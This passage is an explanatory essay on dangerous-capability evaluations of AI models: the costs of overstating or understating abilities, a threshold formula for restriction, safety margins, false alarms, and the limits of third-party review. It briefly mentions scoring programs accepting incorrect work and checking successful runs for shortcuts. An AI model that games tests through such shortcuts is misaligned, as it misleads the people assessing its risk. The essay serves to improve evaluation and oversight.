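If developers overstate a model's abilities, they may restrict useful work, such as harmless biology research, for no benefit. Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore a later, correct warning. If developers understate the model's abilities, they may release it without the safeguards it needs. They can later add filters to a model that runs on their own computers, but they can't recall one that others have downloaded.

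A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the decision. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, R the cost of restricting a harmless model, and H the harm from releasing a dangerous one without safeguards. If safeguards would prevent that harm, restriction has the lower expected cost when

q > R / (R + H)

If the harm would be 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, developers should restrict the model once q passes 5%. They do not have to show that the model is probably dangerous.

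This is the main argument for cautious thresholds, which trigger safeguards before a model clearly reaches a dangerous level. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin, because better prompts or supporting software may reveal more ability. For example, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate on hacking tests at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a safety threshold.

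But a score is a lower bound only if the successes are real. If a scoring program accepts incorrect work, true ability may be lower than the score, and adding a margin makes the error worse. The right margin is also uncertain because it varies by test. More computing added 0.3 points on one of McFadyen and colleagues' tests and nearly 12 on another.

Cautious thresholds also produce more false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a cautious test flags all five along with a quarter of the harmless ones. About 24 of its 29 warnings would be false. The test may still be worthwhile, but only if the harm is great enough and people understand that a warning does not mean the model is probably dangerous. Developers also need a way to lift restrictions that better tests show are unnecessary.

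A developer that relies on a low score to justify releasing a model should report the tools, prompts and computing limits used in testing, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. It should also explain the size of its safety margin. If the developer claims that a model has a dangerous ability, readers need to know how many attempts the model had, how those compare with the attempts people had, and whether anyone checked the successful runs for shortcuts. Both claims need an estimate of uncertainty.

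Some of these details could help attackers, so Reed and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent organisation that can publicly confirm whether the testing was sound. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the limits of this arrangement, because OpenAI had to approve METR's public account. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.
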